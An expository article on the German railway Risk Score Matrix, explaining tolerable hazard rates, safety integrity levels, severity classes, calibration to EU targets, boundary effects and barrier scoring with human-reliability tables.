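# Risk matrices from railway safety engineering and their use for non-railway hazards

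## Risk, hazards and the railway standards behind the matrix

A risk matrix is a table for sorting hazards. One axis lists classes of harm, from a light injury to an accident with many deaths, and the other lists classes of frequency. Each cell is labelled with a verdict such as "tolerable" or "intolerable". Engineers use the table to decide which hazards need work, and how much. German railway signalling has an unusually strict version, the Risk Score Matrix, in which the cells stand for actual failure rates and European law sets the line between tolerable and intolerable cells. It gives the highest rate at which a piece of signalling equipment may fail dangerously. Shipping, weather services, computer security and, lately, AI safety use similar-looking tables. Whether those tables mean the same thing depends on what the railway matrix is based on.

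### From a stuck contact to a derailment

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to an accident, and the *accident* is the event that does the harm. For example, a switch ("points" in Britain) is the movable piece of track that sends a train one way or the other. A detector reports its position to the signalling equipment, which clears a signal only if the report matches the intended route. If a contact in the detector sticks, the detector may report that the switch is set straight on when it is set to the diverging track. That condition is a hazard even if there is no train for miles. The accident would be a fast train running onto the diverging track and derailing.

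European law also distinguishes hazard from risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) defines a hazard as "a condition that could lead to an accident" and *risk* as the frequency of harmful accidents and incidents together with the severity of the harm. The same stuck contact is a small risk in a siding where wagons roll at walking pace and a large one on a main line.

Between the hazard and the accident stand *barriers*. The driver may see that the switch lies wrong and brake, which can work at low speed and hardly at all at high speed. An independent device may stop the train. The European Commission counts as a barrier any technical, operational or organisational measure outside the system under assessment that makes the hazard rarer or its consequences milder. The driver qualifies because the legal definition of a "technical system" leaves out human operators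 and their actions. (It leaves out maintenance work too, though the maintenance manuals count as part of the product.)

Braband (2012), in *Rapid Risk Assessment of Technical Systems in Railway Automation*, the main public account of the Risk Score Matrix, adds a further condition that the organisation running the system must control its barriers, since it has to enforce them during operation. He applies this condition a little loosely to the switch, because his mitigating factors include the even chance that the switch does not lie in the branching direction, which nobody enforces.

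The chain gives a simple piece of arithmetic:

accident frequency = hazard rate × probability that the hazard becomes an accident

If a hypothetical detector gives a wrong report once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), and one wrong report in ten ends in a derailment, then derailments occur at 10⁻⁸ per hour. The railway uses the formula in reverse. It starts with the derailment rate it will accept and divides that by the probability that a wrong report ends in a derailment, which gives the highest acceptable rate of wrong reports. Weaker barriers raise this probability, so the equipment has to give wrong reports correspondingly less often.

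### Tolerable hazard rates and safety integrity levels

The result of that division is the *tolerable hazard rate* (THR), the highest rate at which a hazard is acceptable. For the wrongly reported switch on a line with fast passenger trains, Braband arrives at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour per switch, before any allowance for barriers. A single switch at that rate would give one wrong report in about 114,000 years. The limit applies to each switch separately, so a network of 10,000 switches, each exactly at its limit, would give a wrong report roughly every eleven years.

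A THR applies to a hazard. The people who design the detector and write its software also need to know how rigorous their work must be, so the standards use the *safety integrity level* (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4. Each grade covers a factor of ten in THR. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, give the four bands in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*; the right-hand column below converts them into years of continuous operation.

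| SIL | THR per hour and per function | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 114,000 to 11,400 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 11,400 to 1,140 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1,140 to 114 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 114 to 11 years |

The switch, at 10⁻⁹, falls on the strictest limit of SIL 4. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which is right for that limit but overstates the time between failures about tenfold at the other end of the band.

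Both a rate and a grade are needed because equipment fails in two different ways. A contact that wears out fails at random, and engineers can estimate how often. A line of software that confuses left and right for one rare combination of routes fails every time that combination comes up, and only then. The European Commission calls this a *systematic failure*, one that recurs under particular inputs or conditions. Nobody has a good way to predict the rate of such mistakes, so the SIL represents a level of discipline in design and checking that should keep them out.

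*Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, a paper from a 2019 conference of railway signalling engineers, calls the relationship between SILs and failure rates "somewhat equivocal" because the European standards treat systematic failures as inherently unquantifiable but include tables that match each SIL to a failure rate. The criticism seems fair. A SIL 4 certificate is good evidence that the developers followed the SIL 4 rules, but it is not a measurement of a 10⁻⁹ failure rate, which no test programme of realistic length could provide.

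The supplier takes over once the THR is set. The European technical report CLC/TR 50451 (*Railway applications*, in the preview by the standards seller iTeh) assigns the supplier all the work on the equipment side. The supplier traces the causes of each hazard, divides the THR among the functions that can produce it, looks up each function's SIL in the table, and then divides the rates again among the physical parts. In the switch example, the first division is trivial because only one function, monitoring the switch, can produce the wrong report.

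### Words, classes or numbers

A *qualitative* analysis describes risk in words. For example, an experienced engineer might judge that a derailment at a particular switch is unlikely but would be severe, and write that down. This method is quick, but it gives an outsider very little to check.

A *quantitative* analysis assigns a number to every step in the sequence that leads to an accident. For the switch, it would need failure rates for the detector's parts, the density and speed of traffic, the probability that a driver reacts in time, and the number of people a derailment would kill. The analyst then combines these in something like a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that can cause it. Braband, who works for the signalling manufacturer Siemens, says such analyses can be "quite time-consuming and tedious".

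A *semi-quantitative* analysis falls between them. The analyst chooses from a short list of classes, each standing for a range of numbers, and reads the result from a table calculated in advance. For the switch, the analyst ticks "multiple fatalities" without estimating whether the number is four or seven. Risk matrices work this way, as do risk graphs, where the analyst makes a few branching choices, and risk priority numbers, which are found by multiplying class numbers.

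Braband lists twenty signalling functions as examples, from detecting whether a stretch of track is vacant to supervising a train's maximum speed. A full quantitative study of each would take a very long time, so a faster method is useful. Braband thinks an analyst who already knows the system and its conditions of use could learn the Risk Score Matrix in a day, but he reports no trial with analysts.

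Risk tables are easy to draw up, but Braband concedes that the existing semi-quantitative methods often lacked justification and that it was unclear whether their results could be trusted. This mattered more because the European Union was trying to open up its rail market at the time. In the preamble to *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009), the European Commission complains that member states had been carrying out their own assessments of systems that other member states had already proven safe.

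The solution was mutual recognition, which means that once an independent assessor has accepted a system under the regulation, an assessor elsewhere may not reopen the question. This applies only if the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and the original analysis used equivalent acceptance criteria. A maker of switch detectors would benefit from this rule, but a safety authority can accept it only if the first analysis was sound. A matrix whose author chose the classes by intuition gives no such assurance. The railways therefore needed a method that was quick enough to apply to a long list of functions and whose construction an outsider could audit.

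### Who issues what

Four sets of documents stand behind the German matrix.

| Document | Purpose | Earlier edition | In force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 | General process for railway safety and reliability | 1999 | 2017, amended 2024 |
| EU regulation on risk assessment | Legal routes to accepting a risk | No 352/2009 | No 402/2013, amended 2015 |
| DIN VDE V 0831-101 | Rules for building semi-quantitative methods | 2011 | 2022 |
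| DIN VDE V 0831-103 | The Risk Score Matrix, applied to signalling functions | 2014 | 2020 |

EN 50126 comes from CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards. The Estonian standards body's catalogue (EVS, *Railway Applications*, 2024) describes its first part as a process for managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over the whole life of a system. The second part deals with safety. The standard's worldwide counterpart is IEC 62278, which the International Electrotechnical Commission reissued in two parts in 2025. Part 2 of the IEC's *Railway applications* (2025) expressly sets no targets for specific railway applications, and the risk matrix classes in an annex to Part 1 are only examples. Following the process therefore does not establish, for example, how rare a wrong switch report has to be.

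The limit comes from the 2009 EU regulation. Under it, the railway or manufacturer proposing a change, called the "proposer", first decides whether the change is significant for safety. If it is, a competent team lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard. The proposer may set aside hazards whose risk is so small that no extra measure would be reasonable, as long as the discarded risks together stay below a defined share of the total risk. For each remaining hazard, the European Commission offers three ways to show that the risk is acceptable.

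If codes of practice (established rules) for switch detectors already deal with the wrong report, the proposer applies them and the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis. The codes must be relevant to the hazard and available to anyone who wants to use them. They should also be widely acknowledged in the railway industry. If they are not, the proposer has to justify them to the assessor.

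The proposer compares the new detector with a *reference system* already in service. The reference system must have a proven safety record, perform similar functions, and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. It must also be good enough to gain approval today.

*Explicit risk estimation* is used for hazards that neither of the other routes covers. The proposer estimates frequency and severity and compares the result with a legal criterion. For technical failures that can lead directly to catastrophe, the criterion is a rate of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, and the German matrix is calibrated to this figure. The European Commission also wants the estimate to be robust, so that minor changes in the assumptions do not produce significantly different requirements. This is difficult for any method built on classes, because a small change can move a case across a class boundary.

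The proposer chooses the route, and the assessor may not impose one. The Risk Score Matrix is used only in explicit estimation, which the Commission associated with complex or innovative changes. An ordinary switch detector built to the usual rules, for example, may never be assessed with a matrix.

Regulation 402/2013 repealed its predecessor and kept the three routes. In 2015 the European Commission renamed the criteria for technical systems "harmonised design targets". The EU's railway agency (ERA) still presents the amended regulation as the current method in its *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*.

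The two German documents come between the general process and the legal limit. Both are pre-standards (the "V" is for *Vornorm*), which have less standing than full standards. Part 101 sets out how to construct and apply a semi-quantitative method so that its results are dependable; Braband counts 28 requirements in the 2011 edition. The table of contents for that edition, published by the German electrical engineers' association VDE (2011), already lists the Risk Score Matrix in an annex, with setting a switch as the first worked example. According to the publisher's page, the current edition, VDE's *Electric signalling systems for railways* (2022), is limited to functional safety and excludes security (protection against deliberate attack), and no regional or international standard covers the same subject.

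Part 103 exists because one of part 101's 28 requirements is a user manual for every semi-quantitative method. DIN's *Electric signalling systems for railways* (2014), the entry for the withdrawn first edition, describes part 103 as that manual for the Risk Score Matrix. The manual defines the parameters, derives a THR and a SIL for each of a set of generic signalling functions, and ends with a proof that the method meets part 101's rules. According to VDE, a project may adopt the ready-made THRs and SILs only if it can demonstrate that the framework conditions behind them hold in its own case.

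### What an outsider can read

Unlike the EU regulations, the German pre-standards are not free to read. *Electric signalling systems for railways* (2020), DIN's catalogue entry for the current part 103, lists German as the original language and a price from 207.54 euros. Readers without a copy can find the method in Braband's paper, which prints the matrix, the severity classes and several of the score tables.

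The paper is from 2012, two years before part 103 first appeared. Braband built his matrix to the 2011 edition of part 101 and tied it to the limit in Regulation 352/2009, and newer texts have since replaced both. His numbers may therefore differ from those in the edition now in force. He gives only the key arguments that the method conforms to part 101 and refers readers to two doctoral theses for examples of a complete validation.

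## Severity classes, hazard rates and the line between tolerable and intolerable

The Risk Score Matrix, as Braband published it, has severity classes A to E across the top and hazard rates down the side. The analyst picks the class that fits the accident, goes down that column to the line between "intolerable" and "tolerable", and takes the rate at the line as the tolerable hazard rate (THR), before any credit for barriers. The wrongly reported switch on a fast passenger line falls in class E, which gives a THR of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The definitions of the classes and the position of the line leave the most room for dispute.

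### Five classes of harm

A risk matrix needs a single scale for deaths and injuries. Railways use *fatalities and weighted injuries* (FWI), in which a death counts as 1 and an injury as a fraction of that. According to *Risk management*, a page from the British rail safety body RSSB, Britain's rail industry uses FWI to measure both safety performance and risk. In Braband's classes, a serious injury works out at 0.1 and a light one at 0.01.

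| Class | Accident | FWI range | Typical FWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Less than one light injury | below 0.01 | none given |
| B | One light injury | 0.01 to below 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | One serious injury or several light ones | 0.02 to below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | One death or several serious injuries | 0.2 to below 2 | 1 |
| E | Several deaths | 2 and above | 5 |

The class limits correspond to numbers of casualties. Class C begins at 0.02 FWI, which is two light injuries, class D at 0.2, which is two serious injuries, and class E at 2, which is two deaths. Class B is therefore much narrower than its neighbours and covers little besides a single light injury. Twenty light injuries make 0.2 FWI and so belong in the same class as a death.

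A hazard can have many outcomes, so the analyst must know which one to classify. Braband uses a typical bad outcome, meaning one worse than average but short of the worst case. In a hypothetical record of 100 derailments, 90 hurt nobody, nine kill one person each and one kills 50. The average is 0.59 FWI, which is class D, and the worst case is class E. Without the derailment that killed 50, the average drops to 0.09 FWI, which is class C. Braband warns that railway accident statistics are often skewed in this way. On a natural reading, the typical bad outcome is one death with or without that derailment, so the hazard stays in class D.

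He gives no percentile, so "bad" is still a matter of judgement. The German standard leaves less to the analyst's judgement. Braband (2021), in an article on risk analysis for driverless trains, reports that part 103 describes its severity classes by types of accident, which its developers checked against the accident database of Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway. For each type, they used a severity that was above the mean but still credible.

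The analyst has to read the definitions of these types closely. "Running into an obstacle" covers only objects that fill part of the space a train needs, mostly near the ground, such as a tree or a forgotten brake shoe. Another train standing there because the track-vacancy detection has failed does not count as an obstacle. The types reflect shunting, regional and conventional long-distance traffic, and German statistics contain few high-speed accidents, so Braband asks for a separate argument above 160 km/h and, if necessary, a higher class.

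### Rates in steps of √10

The rates run from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. Each step down divides the rate by √10, about 3.16, which Braband rounds to 3, so the three lowest rates are 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁹. Two steps make a factor of exactly ten, the width of one SIL, so each SIL contains two rates. SIL 4 contains 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁹, SIL 3 contains 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁸, and so on up to SIL 1. The highest rate, 10⁻⁵, falls just outside the SIL 1 band. The scale uses steps this small mainly because one point of barrier score is worth one step.

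The German matrix uses hazard rates, although the guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* is that a matrix strictly applies to accidents. To deal with this difference, the analysis starts by assuming that there are no barriers between the hazard and the accident. Every wrong switch report is then assumed to cause a derailment, so the hazard rate equals the accident rate. Barriers are taken into account afterwards and raise the tolerable hazard rate.

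Analysts can make a tenfold error if they lose track of whether a rate already accounts for barriers. Suppose one wrong report in ten ends in a derailment. The limit for derailments is 10⁻⁹, so the detector may give wrong reports at 10⁻⁸. A second analyst who thinks 10⁻⁸ does not yet account for barriers will apply the one-in-ten chance again and allow 10⁻⁷. Derailments would then occur at 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit, though every entry in the paperwork would look reasonable. Braband lists this ambiguity among the known problems of risk matrices.

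### How large is a function?

The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to a single function, so the result depends on what the analyst counts as a function. Braband uses the definition in a draft European standard for rail vehicles, prEN 15380-4, which describes a function as a purpose stated without reference to the physical means of achieving it. The standard divides functions into up to five levels. Level 1 is a broad domain, level 2 is a set of activities within it, and level 3 is a specific activity, such as "monitor switch", that should be supported by a single subsystem where possible. Braband applies the matrix at level 3 and considers levels 4 and 5 too detailed.

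The limit on a piece of equipment depends on how finely the analyst divides its functions. An analyst might split "monitor switch" into ten smaller functions, such as reading the left-hand contact, reading the right-hand contact and comparing the two. If each is put in class E with its own limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, together they may produce a wrong report at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit for the same equipment treated as one function. Combining functions has the opposite effect. A single function called "protect the route", covering twenty switches, would leave each switch a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour if they shared it equally. The Ministry of Defence warns of a similar trick, which it calls "accident splitting", in which one safety issue is divided into several accidents that each look less risky.

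Even at level 3, the total allowance depends on how finely the functions are divided. Braband's list has separate entries for monitoring a switch and for locking it, and a failure of either could derail a fast train at the same place, so the two together have an allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁹ at each switch. Other projects divide the work much more finely. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), part of an EU research programme, covers three onboard modules for automatic trains with 45 functions between them, including sounding the horn and requesting the holding brake. If all 45 could lead directly to catastrophe and each had its own 10⁻⁹, the allowance for one train would be 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is an upper bound, since not every failure is catastrophic.

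The EU railway agency's *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017) defines the hour in an hourly failure rate as an hour of operation of the system whose function fails. A trackside detector that runs day and night operates for 8,760 hours a year. Equipment on a train in service for twelve hours a day operates for half as many, so at the same hourly rate it may fail half as often per year.

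### Fixing the line

*Calibration* uses a limit from outside the matrix to fix the line between tolerable and intolerable cells, which even well-defined axes do not determine. Braband uses the 2009 regulation's limit for direct catastrophes, known until 2015 as the *risk acceptance criterion for technical systems* (RAC-TS). This limit fixes a single point in the table, the bottom of column E. The rest of the line, to the left of that point, has to come from some further rule.

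The limit comes from outside the matrix but not from outside the railway industry. Braband, an engineer at a signalling manufacturer, proposed a criterion of this kind in *A Harmonised Risk Acceptance Criterion for Technical Systems in European Railways* (2007), after the railway manufacturers' association UNIFE had formally agreed to it. The document history in Jovicic (2008), an earlier guide from the agency, lists him among UNIFE's representatives in the working group on the regulation. He therefore helped to shape the limit and then calibrated his matrix against it. That alone does not make the limit suspect. A regulatory committee adopted it, and the agency's 2017 guide describes the targets as matching existing European railway practice and similar to safety levels in civil aviation.

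For class D, Braband's example is a level crossing that fails to protect road traffic. The typical bad outcome is one death, and he reads off 10⁻⁸ per hour per crossing. With both limits known, one can compare the harm they permit:

tolerated harm = tolerable hazard rate × typical FWI

Class E: 10⁻⁹ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ FWI per hour

Class D: 10⁻⁸ × 1 = 1 × 10⁻⁸ FWI per hour

A single function at the class E limit would thus cause one weighted fatality in about 23,000 years of operation, and a function at the class D limit would cause one in about 11,400 years. The tolerable rate of weighted fatalities is half as high for large accidents as for small ones, which is the "slight risk aversion" that Braband mentions.

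It is fair to describe the matrix as averse to large accidents, but this depends on which class one starts from. If one starts from Braband's class D limit of 10⁻⁸, equal harm would put the class E limit at 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the actual limit of 10⁻⁹ is the stricter of the two available steps. But the law fixes the class E limit, and the analyst derives the others from it. Keeping to 5 × 10⁻⁹ FWI per hour would then give class D a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹, which falls between the steps at 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, and Braband uses the laxer one. Starting from class E, the apparent aversion to large accidents is a slightly more lenient limit for accidents with one death.

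The limits in the remaining columns follow from one of part 101's conditions, that requirements be proportional to risk. If classes C and B may cause the same 10⁻⁸ FWI per hour as class D, their typical values of 0.1 and 0.01 FWI give hazard rate limits of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. Class A has no safety requirement. The table shows the complete line. Its entries for B and C come from this calculation, and those for D and E match Braband's worked examples.

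| Hazard rate per hour | SIL | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | none | intolerable | intolerable | intolerable | intolerable |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | intolerable | intolerable | intolerable | intolerable |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | **limit** | intolerable | intolerable | intolerable |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | tolerable | intolerable | intolerable | intolerable |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2 | tolerable | **limit** | intolerable | intolerable |
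| 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 | tolerable | tolerable | intolerable | intolerable |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 | tolerable | tolerable | **limit** | intolerable |
| 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 | tolerable | tolerable | tolerable | intolerable |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4 | tolerable | tolerable | tolerable | **limit** |

### The European targets of 2015

When Braband built his matrix, EU law set a numerical limit only for catastrophes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) filled part of the gap. It kept the limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for a *catastrophic accident*, which typically affects a large number of people and kills several, and added a limit of 10⁻⁷ for a *critical accident*, which typically affects "a very small number of people" and kills at least one. For an accident with one death, the European limit is ten times the 10⁻⁸ in Braband's class D, which lowers the SIL from 3 to 2.

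Braband classifies accidents by the harm they cause, whereas the Commission's definitions start with how many people the accident affects. Jovicic has the analyst ask how much of the train the accident could credibly affect. The target is 10⁻⁹ if it could affect the whole train or a large part of it, as when a train derails at high speed, and 10⁻⁷ if it affects one small area, as when a single door opens at the wrong moment. People outside the train count too, including those who live beside a line that carries dangerous goods. Even with many people at risk, the railway or manufacturer may use 10⁻⁷ if it can show that several deaths are not credible, for example because the trains run slowly. It must record that argument and have an independent assessor check it.

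Jovicic puts a "very small number" at typically no more than five people and probably no more than three. If a failure endangers a gang of five track workers and would typically kill all of them, it is a critical accident under the agency's upper figure, with a target of 10⁻⁷. In the German matrix, the same failure scores 5 on the FWI scale, the typical value of class E, so the limit is 10⁻⁹, which is a hundred times stricter.

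The agency's 2013 proposal, quoted in the mailing-list post *Who applies risk acceptance principles*, was stricter in some respects than the final text. It applied 10⁻⁹ to accidents that affect "a group of people" and cause deaths, severe injuries or major environmental damage. The lower category covered an individual. The final text omits injuries and environmental damage, and its lower category covers a few people instead of an individual. For failures that can only injure, a railway has to use another method or find its own criterion.

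Foreste and colleagues did that. They took over 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ and added 10⁻⁶ for "marginal" accidents, with injuries but no deaths, and 10⁻⁵ for "insignificant" ones, with a possible minor injury. Their explanation for the added values is only that they used "a similar approach". Next to the German limits, theirs look like this:

| Typical outcome | German matrix | EU targets, with additions by Foreste and colleagues |
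|---|---|---|
| Several deaths | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| One death | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| One serious injury | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| One light injury | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

The European values are looser by one SIL in every row below the top one. With the same FWI weights as before, each of the three lower rows permits 10⁻⁷ FWI per hour, and the top row permits 5 × 10⁻⁹. The permitted risk from large accidents is therefore one twentieth of that from small ones, compared with half in the German matrix. This factor of twenty comes from leaving out the step at 10⁻⁸. A society might want such strong aversion to disasters, but neither the regulation nor the project justifies the factor.

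The disagreement has limited legal effect. Under the European Commission's text, the targets are the strictest that anyone can require for mutual recognition. A member state can insist on more only through a formally notified national rule, and only to preserve its existing level of safety. A manufacturer may still choose 10⁻⁸ for its level crossings. Braband wrote in 2021 that the 2020 edition of part 103 follows the current regulation, and that its level of risk matches what German main-line railways accept today. The targets also apply only to electronics, because the Commission excluded purely mechanical systems. They cover the detector that reports the switch position but not a switch rail that breaks.

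### The example matrix in EN 50126

CENELEC's general process standard, *EN 50126-1* (2017), places risk matrix calibration and acceptance categories in an informative annex, which nobody is obliged to follow. Its example matrix is looser than the German one. The rows are words for frequency, such as "frequent" or "improbable", and the columns run from "insignificant" to "catastrophic". Each cell holds one of four acceptance categories: intolerable, undesirable, tolerable or negligible. "Undesirable", which has no counterpart in the German matrix, is for risks that a railway should accept only if it cannot practicably reduce them.

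Each railway is supposed to supply the numbers for its matrix. *Is it safe enough* (van Veen, 2017), a railway safety conference paper, explains that an organisation can draw up its own matrix with values that suit it, provided that the values are realistic and top management approves them. The names of the severity classes also vary in meaning. According to Global Railway Review, one death is "critical" in EN 50126, whereas Italian practice has treated it as "catastrophic". Under the 2015 targets, the target rates for those two classes would differ by a factor of 100.

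The switch example shows why frequency terms need to be calibrated. Suppose a detector gives wrong reports at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Someone who looks after one switch would expect a wrong report once in 1,140 years and could fairly call it "improbable". A network manager with 10,000 such switches would see one about every six weeks and might well call it "frequent". They would put the same detector in different rows of the matrix. The German matrix avoids this by stating its rates per hour and per switch, so both would find that the detector's rate exceeds the class E limit by a factor of 100.

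The Ministry of Defence concludes that risk matrices in general help to compare issues within one system but are poor at measuring absolute risk, and that nobody should use them to check whether a system meets a numerical target. The Risk Score Matrix attempts something close to that. It can do so because its output is the hazard rate at the line between tolerable and intolerable risk, and the supplier then has to demonstrate by other means that the system meets that rate.

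The German matrix, however, is calibrated only to a limit for each function. In *The Risk Matrix in Railway*, Fang, Pasquier and Khattra (2023) argue that an organisation will probably miss its overall safety targets if its risk matrix is not linked to them, and they propose a method for aligning the two. Jovicic states explicitly that the EU targets do not represent a safety level for a whole railway. The number of deaths a year they would allow across a network depends on how many functions it has and how long they run, and nobody derived 10⁻⁹ from that total.

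### Accidents of 1.9 and 2.0 FWI

An accident with one death and nine serious injuries counts as 1.9 FWI and belongs in class D, with a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour and SIL 3. A tenth serious injury raises the total to 2.0 FWI and moves the accident into class E, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and SIL 4. The harm grows by about 5%, but the limit becomes ten times stricter. The function behind the milder accident may therefore cause 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ FWI per hour, while the function behind the worse one may cause only 2 × 10⁻⁹.

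Both part 101 and EU law demand that small changes in the parameters lead only to small changes in the requirements, and Braband maintains that his method achieves this. That is hard to accept for this pair of accidents, unless a move to the next class counts as a small change. A whole SIL is a large change for a supplier, since Foreste and colleagues write that the SIL has a very significant effect on the development process, its duration and its cost. A supplier therefore has a good reason to prefer 1.9, and the Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that make a risk look lower.

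In practice, an analyst using part 103 picks a type of accident, which the standard's developers have already placed in a severity class, rather than entering a value such as 1.9. This removes much of the temptation to adjust decimals, but there is still a jump between neighbouring accident types. For example, where the standard distinguishes medium from high speed, a small difference in train speed could determine which type applies.

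A better defence of the classes is that a fully quantitative analysis is no more exact. Braband's 2021 article cites his earlier study with Schäbe, which found that only a few uncertain parameters made the result of such an analysis uncertain by more than a factor of ten, so that even the SIL was unclear. Replacing the classes with a smooth formula would remove the jump, but the resulting number could easily be wrong by as much. This is a strong argument against the formula, but a weaker one against adding a severity class between D and E with a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹, a step that is already on the rate scale but that no severity class uses.

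The European targets have a larger step at the same place, where the limit changes by a factor of 100, or two SILs, between a critical and a catastrophic accident. The choice between the two classes can depend on whether five people or slightly more are in danger. The Commission put this step in the same annex as its rule on minor changes in the assumptions. Foreste and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by classing every collision or derailment involving a passenger train as catastrophic, whatever the expected number of deaths.

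### Accidents of 5 and 500 FWI

Class E has no upper limit on severity. A derailment that would typically kill five people and one that would typically kill 500 both have a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the tolerated harm rises from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ FWI per hour. The slight aversion to large accidents disappears at 10 FWI, where the tolerated harm equals that of class D. Above 10 FWI, the matrix allows more expected harm from a large accident than from a single death. Holding the 500-death accident to the same expected harm as the five-death one would require a limit of 10⁻¹¹ per hour, or one failure in about 11 million years, but the SIL scale ends at 10⁻⁹.

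Jovicic compares "the whole train is affected" with the loss of an aircraft in civil aviation, a criterion that also does not depend on the number of seats. This does limited harm for railways, because the number of people on one or two trains roughly caps the casualties in most accidents, and typical bad outcomes are far below that cap. The cap is less reliable for a freight train with dangerous goods in a town, where most of the people at risk are not on board.

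The open class is also a problem on high-speed lines. Braband advises choosing a higher accident class above 160 km/h if necessary, which works for a hazard that starts in C or D. But the wrongly reported switch is already in E, the highest class in his published matrix, and the European targets include no stricter value. An analyst who believes that an accident at a particular switch could typically kill hundreds of people has to address that risk outside the matrix, by adding an independent safeguard or lowering the speed at which trains cross the switch.

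## Barrier scores and the resulting safety requirement

The limits in the matrix leave out barriers, such as a driver who sees the wrongly set switch and stops. The Risk Score Matrix gives points for them, and each point raises the tolerable hazard rate (THR) by one step of the rate scale, a factor of √10:

THR with barriers = THR from the matrix × 10^(points ÷ 2)

The points form a logarithmic scale. A barrier that fails one time in ten allows a hazard rate ten times as high, so it gets two points, and a barrier that fails one time in a hundred gets four. If these two barriers fail independently, both fail together one time in a thousand, which corresponds to the six points the analyst gets by adding their scores.

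All the limits in the matrix lie at the strict end of a SIL band. The first point therefore triples the permitted failure rate but leaves the SIL unchanged, and the second lowers the SIL by one. A supplier gains much more from the second point than from the first.

### Four kinds of barrier

Braband gives points for four kinds of barrier. The examples here are only illustrations.

| Barrier | How it prevents accidents | Example |
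|---|---|---|
| Human action | Someone notices the problem and acts correctly | The driver brakes before the switch |
| Independent technical system | Another device limits the effect of the failure | Train protection stops a speeding train |
| Operational barrier | The way the railway runs its trains reduces the danger | Trains pass a work site slowly |
| Low demand | The failed function is seldom needed | Few trains use the level crossing |

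A technical barrier gets full credit only if it is independent of the failure it is meant to catch. In their analysis of automatic trains, Foreste and colleagues treat automatic train protection as complete and independent protection against overspeeding. If the driving software commands too much power, the protection system brakes the train anyway. A footnote adds the condition that someone has entered the correct data into the protection system. If both systems took a wrong value from the same source, both could fail together.

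Low demand reduces the risk only if staff or a monitoring device can find and deal with a failure before the safety function is next needed. If a railway uses the function once a week and nobody notices a failure until the next use, every failure is still present at the next demand, however rare demands are.

### Scoring human action

Braband counts actions by the driver, other staff, passengers and third persons as human action, such as a passenger using a fire extinguisher correctly. The analyst chooses one row for each of three aspects and adds the points.

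| Aspect | Situation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Skill-based: well known and trained | 4 |
| | Rule-based: follows a rule the person has trained | 2 |
| | Knowledge-based: no routine or rule exists | 0 |
| Work environment | Normal sight, noise, physical forces and weather | 1 |
| | At least one of these is adverse | 0 |
| Stress | Optimal | 1 |
| | Too much or too little to do | 0 |

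The sum runs from 0 to 6. The tables apply only to people with adequate training and experience, and only if the task involves no conflict of goals, such as between safety and performance. Under these conditions, six points would relax the requirement for a class E function a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, or from SIL 4 to SIL 1.

A sum of points corresponds to a probability of 10^(−points ÷ 2) that the person fails, so six points mean one error in a thousand and four points mean one in a hundred. Braband compares his tables to simple screening methods for human reliability, including one that Hinzen validated in a 1993 dissertation. Hinzen's method uses the same three aspects and has long been the usual one in German railways. A paper from ATO-RISK, a German research project on driverless trains, gives error probabilities at half of Hinzen's values (in Oetting and Milius, 2023,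 *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*). They need to be doubled before they are compared with the points.

| Action | Environment | Stress | Points | Error probability from points | Hinzen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | good | optimal | 6 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Skill-based | good | not optimal | 5 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Skill-based | adverse | optimal | 5 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Skill-based | adverse | not optimal | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
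| Rule-based | good | optimal | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rule-based | good | not optimal | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rule-based | adverse | optimal | 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Rule-based | adverse | not optimal | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Knowledge-based | good | optimal | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Knowledge-based | good | not optimal | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Knowledge-based | adverse | optimal | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge-based | adverse | not optimal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

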